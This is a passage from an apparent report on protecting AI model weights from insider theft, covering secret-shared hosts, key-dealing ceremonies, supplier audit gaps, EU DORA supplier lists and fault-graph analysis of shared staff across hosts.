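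McMullan was Ward's supervisor, so a rule like the payment industry's would have prohibited pairing them. The rule wouldn't have helped, because the robbers used threats rather than the chain of command. Prosecutors later accused Ward of taking part willingly, but a court acquitted him, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences guide by Bunn and Sagan. They conclude that screening can't stop people from protecting their families.

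At the Brink's-Mat warehouse near Heathrow in 1983, two guards each knew part of the vault combination, an arrangement that combined split knowledge with two-person control. A third employee told the robbers who the two guards were. Armed men poured flammable liquid over them until they gave in, and left with three tons of gold. Splitting the combination did not protect the vault because both guards were in the building at the same time.

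Hosts in different cities would make this kind of robbery much harder, because the robbers would need a gang in each city. A ceremony removes some of that protection by bringing the custodians together on a known date. ICANN's custodians live all over the world and meet in one place only for ceremonies, according to ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*. When shares are dealt, the hosts' representatives could each watch from home over a video link, so robbers would have no single room to attack.

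People also conspire willingly. *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage* (Bunn and Sagan, 2018) cites one database in which insider conspiracies made up about 10 percent of the crimes, and a Sandia study of major heists in which they were more common than lone insiders. The figures may differ because a high-value vault usually takes more than one person to open, so a lone insider is less likely to succeed. Yet when Bunn and a colleague surveyed nuclear security experts, none rated a group of insiders as a highly credible threat.

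If two custodians each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of turning in a given year, and do so independently, the chance that both turn that year is 1 in 100 million. If one in ten of those who turn can persuade the other to join, the chance rises to about 1 in 50,000. The one in ten is made up (the 10 percent in the database measures something else), but even a small chance of persuasion adds more risk than the chance of both turning independently. Custodians who work for different companies and don't know each other are therefore better than two colleagues who see each other every day.

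Routine weakens these rules too. At a Russian nuclear institute, Bunn saw two radiation detectors in the hallway to a vault. Staff switched off the more sensitive one every Thursday because work next door set it off, so any insider planning a theft would have known to wait for a Thursday. The guide also cites tests of 120 types of tamper-evident seal. Testers defeated every type, in about five minutes on average, and the inspection procedures in use didn't detect it. A tamper-evident bag is still worth using for a drive that holds a share, but it shouldn't be the only way to detect that someone copied the share.

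### The two organisations behind Prio

Firefox's usage statistics, mentioned earlier, run on a system called Prio, which gives each of two organisations half of the data. Suppose a browser reports a 1 if some feature crashed. It could split the 1 into 80 and 22 (modulo 101) and send one number to Mozilla's server and the other to the server of the non-profit ISRG. Each server adds up the numbers it receives from all browsers. The operators combine only the two totals, which gives the number of crashes without showing whose browser crashed.

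Each browser splits its own data, so no dealer has access to everything. The two operators, Mozilla and ISRG, have separate staff and credentials, so a Mozilla engineer who wants to see individual reports needs an accomplice at ISRG. This is about as close as any working system comes to what a model owner would want from its hosts.

Separate custodians mostly add coordination work, including the joint debugging and testing described earlier. Dauterman and colleagues give no staff numbers or budget, so the figures here are a rough estimate. Keeping one engineer on call at all times takes about five people, since a week has 168 hours. A single team of five could look after three hosts, but three separate teams need 15 people. If each engineer costs $300,000 a year, the extra ten would cost $3 million a year. A frontier developer could easily afford that, and would probably object more to the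 slower releases.

ISRG now offers its half as a service called Divvi Up, so an organisation collecting data can run one server and leave the other to ISRG. This makes ISRG a common link between many systems, but a fairly harmless one, because its staff can reach only one share of each customer's data. A similar non-profit could hold one share of each of several developers' models, provided that no developer gave it two shares of the same model. It would need far more hardware than Prio does, because running a language model takes much more computation than adding up crash reports.

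Even systems with separate operators are worth checking for shared buildings. For private DNS, Dauterman and colleagues list Equinix among the companies that have committed to run the proxies that hide who is making a query. If an operator of the other half of the system rents space from Equinix, Equinix would run a proxy and also have physical access to that operator's servers.

### A ceremony for dealing shares of a model

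No developer has published a procedure for dealing shares of a model's weights to separate hosts. The procedure below is illustrative and untested, and combines parts of the root key ceremony, the payment rules and the refresh methods described earlier.

1. The owner sets up a deployment team for each host. Nobody belongs to two teams, and nobody has moved between them since the last refresh. The teams have different managers, who don't report to the same person below the chief executive.
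2. Each host creates an encryption key in its own hardware and sends the witnesses a fingerprint of it by a separate route.
3. Reviewers from at least two hosts read the splitting program in advance. On the day, an outside auditor confirms that the splitting machine is running the version they read.
4. Two engineers from different teams start the machine on camera. It reads the encrypted model, splits it, and encrypts each share with the right host's key.
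5. Each team delivers one share. The payment rules forbid sending enough parts to form a key through the same channel (SECURITM gives different courier services as an example), so each share gets its own line or courier.
6. The hosts run test questions on the shares. If the answers match the original model's, the owner's staff destroy the machine's drives and the keys that open every stored copy, with the auditor watching.
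7. The hosts refresh the shares between themselves before serving any users. Each host and the auditor keep a copy of the film and the logs.

The test comes before the owner destroys the original because a faulty split would otherwise lose the model. The refresh makes any single share that leaked during the ceremony useless, but it can't help if the machine leaked all of them.

Witnesses can spot an engineer pocketing a drive, but not a program writing a second copy. The review in step 3 provides most of the protection against that, but the programmer knows the program better than any reviewer. The root key ceremony largely avoids this weakness because the key stays inside a special-purpose device that makes it very hard to export, but no such device can split a model of this size.

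Destroying the original is also much harder than destroying a key. Under ICANN's policy, staff must destroy an expired root key at the next ceremony at each site, and they may not archive it. They can do this because the key is generated inside a module at a ceremony, so they know from the start how many copies there are. A model's owner has no such count, and *Security*, a talk on protecting weights published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says developers sometimes still keep weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops. Filming the destruction of one machine's drives wouldn't prove much about those copies.

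### Keys are small and weights are not

The table compares the root key with the trillion-weight model used earlier.

| | Root signing key | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 2,048 bits | 2 terabytes, about 8 billion times as large |
| Use | Every three months | Every word of output |
| Replacement | After about five years | With every new version, perhaps weekly |
| First copy | In a module, in front of witnesses | In a training cluster |

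ICANN starts planning each ceremony six months ahead, and its policy requires only that it be able to hold one at 30 days' notice. A developer that updates its weights weekly would need 52 ceremonies a year. If each takes 12 people for a day, that is 624 person-days, or about three full-time staff. The cost is small, but by the fortieth ceremony of the year the witnesses may not be paying attention. Fewer, larger updates would help, and so would replacing some of the witnesses at random.

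Frequent ceremonies also give a dishonest engineer more chances. Suppose each ceremony has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong in a way that exposes the whole model. Four a year add 1 in 2,500 to the yearly risk, and 52 add about 1 in 190. At that rate, the ceremonies would be far more dangerous than a single engineer shared by all the hosts. The refresh that hosts run between themselves doesn't have this problem, because it never brings the whole model together. A developer should therefore hold a ceremony only when the weights change.

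### Splitting only the decryption key

The owner could instead encrypt the whole model and split only the key that decrypts it. The key might be only 256 bits long, small enough for three custodians to hold its parts on smart cards, much as ICANN's custodians do. Each host could have a full copy of the encrypted file. A technician who stole a disk, or a courier who copied one, could not decrypt the model without key parts from enough custodians.

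But the hosts can't run the model until somebody rebuilds the key, and then the whole weights are in the memory of every server that uses them. An administrator who can read that memory can copy the weights without a custodian's help. If 100 people at a host can read it, the yearly chance of losing the model is about 1 percent at the recruitment rate used throughout, however carefully the owner protects the key. With additive shares and three separate hosts, the chance is 1 in a million plus the risk from the owner's own staff. An owner that splits only the key would have to rely on enclaves to protect the weights while the model is running. The guarantees Anthropic discusses for that purpose include memory isolation and restricted operator access.

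The custodians would also have to release the key often. If a host has 1,000 servers and each restarts once a month, that is about 33 times a day. A company would not call three people together that often. It would give the key to an automatic service, and whoever administers the service could then decrypt the model alone.

Splitting the key makes more sense for a copy that people rarely need. After dealing the shares, the owner could encrypt the original instead of destroying it, then divide the key among seven custodians, any five of whom could rebuild the key. ICANN uses this threshold to back up the key that protects the root key. If each custodian has a 5 percent chance of losing their part in a year, the chance that fewer than five parts survive is about 0.4 percent. ICANN's holders must prove every year that they still have their parts, so losses are unlikely to build up unnoticed.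 The owner could still fine-tune the model a few times a year, although the model would be whole again during that work. An engineer with access to old backups would find only an encrypted file.

### A data centre with few people in it

Another way to protect the weights is to let almost nobody near them. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) describes a design for buildings that run finished models and can resist attacks by the most capable states. The design divides the system into strictly separate parts and connects them with data diodes, devices that let information through in only one direction. It also restricts physical access, limits connectivity and keeps the software fixed.

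Comer and Young's March 2026 slides, *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, list similar choices, including "minimal on-site presence" and tight limits on what anyone may bring in. The two, a RAND researcher and a consultant, began with a generic data centre and removed every step and feature it could do without. Their approach is close to the advice in Bunn and Sagan's slides to keep people away from vital areas as far as possible.

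A fixed program would solve several of the problems above. Nobody could push a malicious update, and the owner wouldn't need to deal new shares every week. But the building couldn't easily run a newer model or serve the public over the internet. RAND accepts that these limits rule out general use and recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. It says developers could build such a building today with proven technology, but it also recommends detailed design and prototyping, so there is no operating record to judge the design by.

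If ten people can reach a whole model in one building, the yearly chance of theft is about 1 in 1,000, a tenth of what it is with 100 people. Three ordinary hosts with 100 people each and no shared staff lower it to 1 in a million. Three hosts with ten people each would lower it to 1 in a billion, and practically all of the remaining risk would then come from the owner's own staff and the splitting program. This comparison is unfair to RAND's design in one respect, because someone inside the building may still be unable to get at the weights.

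A developer can't put a share in each of three such buildings and run the model between them. Hosts that compute on shares have to send masked numbers both ways at every multiplication, and a diode blocks one direction. The stricter design in the slides allows no networking. The restricted building suits a model that runs whole in one place, or a share that the developer only wants to store. Hosts that compute together can still use the design's locked-down software, short list of people and searches at the door.

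## Tracing subcontractors and staffing chains

A developer can keep custodians apart only if it knows who they are, but many of the people near its shares work for companies it has never dealt with. In supplier management, a company the developer has a contract with, such as host A, is a third party. A supplier of that company, such as a repair firm that A hires, is a fourth party, and an agency that lends technicians to the repair firm is a fifth.

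The developer's contract with A specifies what A must deliver, such as uptime, encryption and a locked cage. It rarely specifies who employs the person who replaces a failed disk, because A wants to be free to change repair firms without asking its customers. A may not know who the technician will be either, since its contract with the repair firm probably requires a technician within a few hours, but not a particular one. The number of companies to check also grows quickly along the chain. If each of three hosts has 20 suppliers whose staff can enter its machine rooms or log in to its servers, and each supplier uses five others, there are up to 60 fourth parties and 300 fifth parties.

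### What audit reports leave out

Hosts and landlords often hire accountants to examine their security and then show customers the result, usually a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. A SOC 3 report is a shorter version for the public. A company that relies on a subcontractor can use one of two methods. Under the inclusive method, the auditor also examines the subcontractor's safeguards. Under the carve-out method, the company leaves those safeguards out of both the report's description and the tests. The company's management chooses the method, according to a comparison table published by the US Department of Labor (2022). The audit firm Schellman links this choice to the difficulty of getting a subcontractor to cooperate fully with another company's audit.

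An audit's carve-outs can exclude the people a developer worries about. One colocation operator's audit report for the year to April 2025 lists two outside firms that supply data-centre staffing and monitoring. The auditors say they did not examine those firms' services, and the report doesn't disclose what safeguards the firms have. The operator has nearly 200 employees and more than 50 data centres. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five people, so the operator would need more than 250 to keep one of its own staff in every building. Most of the technicians who open the cages may therefore be people the audit did not cover.

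Use of that report is also restricted, mainly to the landlord's customers, prospective customers, some business partners and regulators. A developer is the host's customer, not the landlord's, so it may have no right to read the report. It would then have to ask the host to get the names.

Some public reports name subcontractors, so a developer that found the same company in two hosts' reports would learn of a possible link without asking anyone. Finding no match would prove little, though. *Subservice Organizations in SOC Reports*, by Compass IT Compliance, explains that a company has to list a supplier only if its own security commitments depend on that supplier's safeguards. A firm that visits twice a year to repair servers might not be listed.

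Following a chain takes one report for each link. The audit report on Prog Leasing (2026), an American lease-to-own company, names Amazon's cloud and Flexential, which provides data-centre and cloud services. Flexential's *2019 Type 2 SOC 3 Final Report* (2020) names BAE Systems and three colocation providers, including Equinix, and its *Type 2 SOC 3 Report* for the year to October 2023 names Equinix as the host of its European cloud equipment. Equinix says in its report for the year to October 2022 that various outside firms handled environmental protection at one site in Chicago and one in Seoul.

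These reports do not show that an Equinix technician can reach Prog Leasing's data. They cover different years, and an American company might not use Flexential's European cloud. But tracing Prog Leasing's suppliers down to the third layer required reports from three companies, and the search ended with "various" firms and identified no technicians.

A cybersecurity risk management examination is broader and avoids the carve-out. Management is responsible for every safeguard in its security programme, including those that outside firms carry out, and its description has to cover them all. A frontier developer might have enough bargaining power to ask its hosts for one of these examinations. The developer still wouldn't get a list of names, because auditors test whether a company controls access and don't publish who has it.

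### The EU's list of critical suppliers

European financial regulators collect supplier lists themselves. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), banks, insurers and other financial firms keep registers of their information technology contracts. Three supervisory authorities, including the securities markets regulator ESMA, gathered data from these registers, assessed which suppliers mattered most, and gave those suppliers a chance to respond (ESMA, *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers*, 2025). They considered each supplier's importance to the financial system, whether it supported critical functions, and how easily customers could replace it.

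ESMA's *List of designated CTPPs*, published in November 2025, contains 19 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and two colocation operators, Equinix and InterXion. The Stack's *Europe designates 19 tech firms critical suppliers under DORA* also counts Colt as a data-centre operator. The 19 now come under direct EU oversight, according to Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025). There were still 19 in June 2026, according to Equinix's *Inside the Ecosystem* (2026).

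Equinix says it is on the list because its financial customers identified it as supporting critical functions. This is some evidence that registers can expose common suppliers. A single bank's register shows only that the bank uses Equinix, but the combined registers show that much of the financial sector depends on it.

The evidence is weaker for suppliers further down the chain. Equinix's explanation suggests that its own customers named it, so no one had to find a hidden link in the registers. Most of the 19 are well-known companies that people in the industry could have guessed. The published list doesn't show which financial firms share a building or a technician.

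A register like this would also omit some people with keys to the building. Under DORA, technology suppliers are companies that provide services such as cloud computing, software, data analytics or network infrastructure, according to RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* This definition presumably excludes guard companies and cleaners, even though they are near the servers every day.

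A developer with three hosts can do this itself, without a regulator. Its contracts can require the fuller access lists suggested earlier, which would also cover guards and cleaners, and it would have three lists to compare instead of thousands.

### Finding shared equipment before it fails

Zhai, Chen and colleagues (2014) built a system for a closely related comparison, which they describe in *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service*. Some companies rent two clouds so that one can take over if the other fails, and the system is meant to warn them when both clouds depend on the same equipment. The cloud providers may not know that they share it. In one case, a storm in Dublin knocked out a local power source and its backup generator, and Amazon's and Microsoft's clouds in the region were both down for many hours. *A Flexible Architecture for Structural Reliability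 Auditing to the Clouds* (Zhai, 2015) gives the fullest account of the system.

A customer tells an auditing program which systems to compare and what kinds of dependency to look for. Tools inside each system record its network routes, hardware, and software packages. The program turns these records into a fault graph, a diagram of how failures spread. In the graph, an AND gate fails only if everything beneath it fails, and an OR gate fails if anything beneath it does.

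In a small example from Zhai, one system stops if component 1 or component 2 fails, and its backup stops if component 2 or component 3 fails. The program works from the bottom of the graph to the top. The first system's OR gate gives {1} and {2} as ways to fail, and the backup's gives {2} and {3}. The AND gate at the top combines each way the first system can fail with each way the backup can fail, which produces {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2} and {2, 3}. The program then drops any group that contains a smaller group on the list. That leaves {2} and {1, 3}, the smallest groups of components whose failure stops the service. Component 2 can therefore stop the service alone, although the customer thought it would take two failures.

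If the three components fail with probabilities of 10, 20 and 30 percent, the service fails with a probability of 0.2 + 0.03 − 0.006, or 22.4 percent. The subtraction avoids double-counting the cases in which all three fail. Component 2 has failed in 89 percent of service failures, so the program lists it first in its report.

The exact method becomes slow for large systems, so Zhai added a faster one based on sampling. In each round, the program randomly marks each component as working or failed and checks whether the service would stop. If it would, the program records which components had failed. After many rounds, it has found most of the groups of components whose failure would stop the service.

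| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Exact method, 4,176 devices | Every smallest group, in about 17 hours |
| Sampling, 4,176 devices | 92% of the groups, in 90 minutes |
| Exact method, 30,528 devices | About 40 hours |
| Sampling, 30,528 devices | About 90% of the groups, within 3 hours |

The large networks were computer-generated, but the case studies were more realistic. In a model based on a real data centre's network, only 27 of 190 pairs of racks shared no unexpected equipment, so a customer picking at random had a 14 percent chance of choosing one of those pairs. In a small cloud that the researchers built themselves, the management software had put a service and its backup on the same physical server, which the researchers hadn't noticed until they ran the audit.

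All of this work was about outages. The graph also suits additive shares, because a thief must reach every host just as an outage must stop every copy, and Zhai's graphs can also represent thresholds such as two out of three. The sampling method is less suitable for theft. An operator can probably tolerate missing 8 percent of the groups if those groups are unlikely to fail by accident, but a spy might find and use one. A developer with three hosts can use the exact method instead, since its staff have at most seven types of access, however many people there are.

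### Comparing suppliers without showing the lists

Cloud providers generally don't want to reveal their dependencies to each other or anyone else, so Zhai and colleagues included a way to compare lists of dependencies privately. Each provider encrypts every item on its list with its own key, shuffles the items, and passes them to the next provider, which does the same. The order in which the keys are applied doesn't affect the result, so once every provider has encrypted every list, identical items have the same encrypted form. The providers can then count the matches without learning what the matching items are.

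The program calculates a score by dividing the number of items the clouds share by the total number of different items. In an example that Zhai and colleagues presented with the paper, clouds A and B use different internet providers but the same two power sources. They share two items out of four, for a score of 0.5. B and C share only an internet provider, one item out of four, for a score of 0.25. A and C share nothing and score 0, so they are the safest pair. With 100,000 items on each of three lists, the calculations took each cloud about 200 seconds.

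The researchers had found no systematic way to collect information about power supplies, so the prototype couldn't have produced this example from real data or warned anyone about the Dublin storm.

A low score could badly mislead a developer with split weights, because it doesn't show which suppliers the hosts share. Suppose two hosts have 1,000 suppliers each and share only the firm that repairs their servers. They have one supplier in common out of 1,999, so the score is 0.0005 and the hosts look almost completely independent. But one engineer at the repair firm may be able to reach both shares. Two hosts with ten suppliers each might share five harmless ones, such as the electricity company and the caterer, and score 0.33.

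The private comparison also works only if everyone is honest, since a cloud could make itself look more independent by leaving items off its list. Zhai suggests using secure hardware to check how clouds run the program, or having each cloud sign and keep the data it used so that an inspector can spot-check it. The method also assumes that the clouds don't collude with each other or with the auditing program, which is awkward for a developer that wants to check whether its hosts are really separate.

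### From shared firms to shared people

Zhai's system compares equipment and software. The example below extends it to people, an untested idea that is not part of Zhai's work. All the names and numbers in the example are invented.

Suppose a developer splits a model additively between hosts A and B, and both agree to list every firm whose staff can enter their machine rooms or log in to their servers. The lists have two firms in common, a server manufacturer and a cooling company. The developer then asks for the suppliers' subcontractors. It finds that A's repair firm and B's landlord get technicians from the same staffing agency, which neither host had listed because neither pays it.

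Next, the developer asks which sites each shared firm serves, what its staff do there, and who visited both hosts in the past year.

| Shared firm | Work at A | Work at B | People who worked at both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server manufacturer | Repairs inside servers | Repairs inside servers | 2 |
| Cooling company | Pumps on the roof | Pipes inside the racks | 4 |
| Staffing agency | Replaces disks for the repair firm | Remote hands for the landlord | 3 |

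None of the four cooling mechanics can get near the servers at A, so none belongs in both columns of the access table. Five entries remain, but one of the manufacturer's two engineers has since moved to the agency and appears on both firms' lists. The developer therefore has four people to consider.

In a fault graph, the top event is a thief getting both shares. An AND gate connects the two hosts, and each host has an OR gate over everyone who can get its share. Each of the four people appears under both OR gates, so recruiting any one of them is enough to get both shares. With 100 people at each host and the recruitment rate used throughout, the four raise the yearly chance that the model is stolen from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 2,000.

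If the developer had stopped at the first list, it would have found only the manufacturer's two engineers. Even if it had persuaded the manufacturer to send different people to A and B, it would have missed the two other agency technicians, and the engineer who changed jobs would have come back to both sites through the agency. The chance of losing the model would have been about 1 in 2,500, hardly better than before.

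After tracing the agency, the developer can ask it to assign a separate crew to each host, and require both hosts to turn away anyone who has worked at the other. The hosts then need to refresh the shares, in case one of the four had already copied something. The graph can also include people who never visit, such as whoever schedules the agency's crews.

The developer would also have to repeat this tracing. *Preventing Correlated Failures through Snap-Audits* (2017) points out that an audit done before a service starts, as Zhai's was meant to be, can't detect risks that later updates introduce. It proposes checking again at each important change. For staff, the equivalent changes would be a new supplier, a takeover or a new maintenance contract.

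### What a supplier map misses

A map that lists only companies misses people who change employers. It also misses self-employed engineers, who might trade under a company name at one host and work through an agency at another. Matching people by name helps, but spellings vary and some names are very common. Zhai's system needs exact matches, so it identifies routers by internet address and software by name and version number. The closest equivalent for people is a passport or identity-card number, which would work better than a name, but hosts would be understandably reluctant to share those numbers.

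Agency workers are easy to miss because the company that directs them may not be their employer. A repair firm could truthfully list all its employees and still leave out half the people it sends to the data centre. It is therefore better to ask who has held a badge or a login than who is on the payroll. Entry logs give a partial check on the answer.

Companies connected by a takeover can still have different names. InterXion belongs to the American operator Digital Realty, which doesn't appear on the EU's list under its own name. If host A listed InterXion and host B listed Digital Realty, a program that compared company names would find no match. The developer would have to look up every firm's owner and keep the results current.

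Some suppliers don't declare their subcontractors. A repair firm that is short of staff at the weekend might borrow an engineer from a friend's company without telling anyone. These omissions add up along a chain. If each company has a 90 percent chance of declaring any given subcontractor, a shared firm that both hosts hire directly will appear on both lists 81 percent of the time. The staffing agency was two steps down in each chain, so finding it would take four declarations. All four would be made only 66 percent of the time, and a developer would miss about a third of such links even if nobody meant to deceive it.

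Some suppliers may lie about their links, as WoSign and StartCom did about their common ownership. A supplier hiding an overlap has reason to leave the shared name off its list of subcontractors, so the most dangerous links are the least likely to appear. Inspectors can catch some of them on surprise visits, for example by checking the people in the machine room against the list. Bank records of who pays whom would be better evidence, but a developer can't demand them from a cleaning company hired by its host's landlord.

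Even honest suppliers can't report shared dependencies they don't know about. Zhai cites a 2001 tunnel fire in Baltimore that disrupted internet traffic because multiple cables ran through the tunnel. Similarly, a host might not know that its guards and repair crews get their uniforms, badges and background checks from one small firm.

### Privacy, and a list of people worth recruiting

A developer that asks hosts to name their staff is also asking for personal data. European privacy law generally requires a company to have a lawful reason for passing on people's names, employers and movements, and to pass on no more than the purpose needs. The developer has a reasonable case for collecting this data, because the model is valuable and data centres already record their visitors. Collecting home addresses or family details would be harder to justify, although relatives at different hosts are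 a real risk, as the Akhter twins' case suggests. Agency workers who have never heard of the developer may also object, and in some countries their unions may too.

The security objection is more serious. In the example, each host has 100 people with access, and four people have access at both, which makes 196 people in total. A state that approached one of them at random would have about a 2 percent chance of picking one of the four. With the finished map, it could go straight to them. The developer would in effect have done the research that an intelligence service does before it recruits anyone.

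A capable state could do some of this research without the map. Engineers often list their employers online, and a maintenance firm's schedule would show who visits which sites. But the map would be more complete than anything the state could assemble from outside, and whoever stole it would have to approach fewer people who might report the contact. The danger is therefore greatest if the map is in an ordinary shared folder that hundreds of the developer's staff, and any AI assistant they use, can read.

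Cryptographic protocols that reveal only the matching items on two lists could avoid creating a full map. Each host could encrypt the names of everyone with access, and the developer would learn four names instead of 196. This would suit privacy law better, since most people's names would never leave their own host. A dishonest host could still add guessed names to its list to find out whether a particular person worked for the other host. Limiting each list to people who hold one of that host's badges or logins would make this harder, provided somebody checked the list against the access system.

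The four names remain sensitive until the developer separates the crews and the hosts refresh the shares. After that, none of the four people can reach more than one current share, so the list is much less useful to a recruiter. The developer could then delete the list from its own systems, and an outside auditor could keep an encrypted copy. If the weights turned up for sale a year later, investigators would want to know who had once been able to take both shares.
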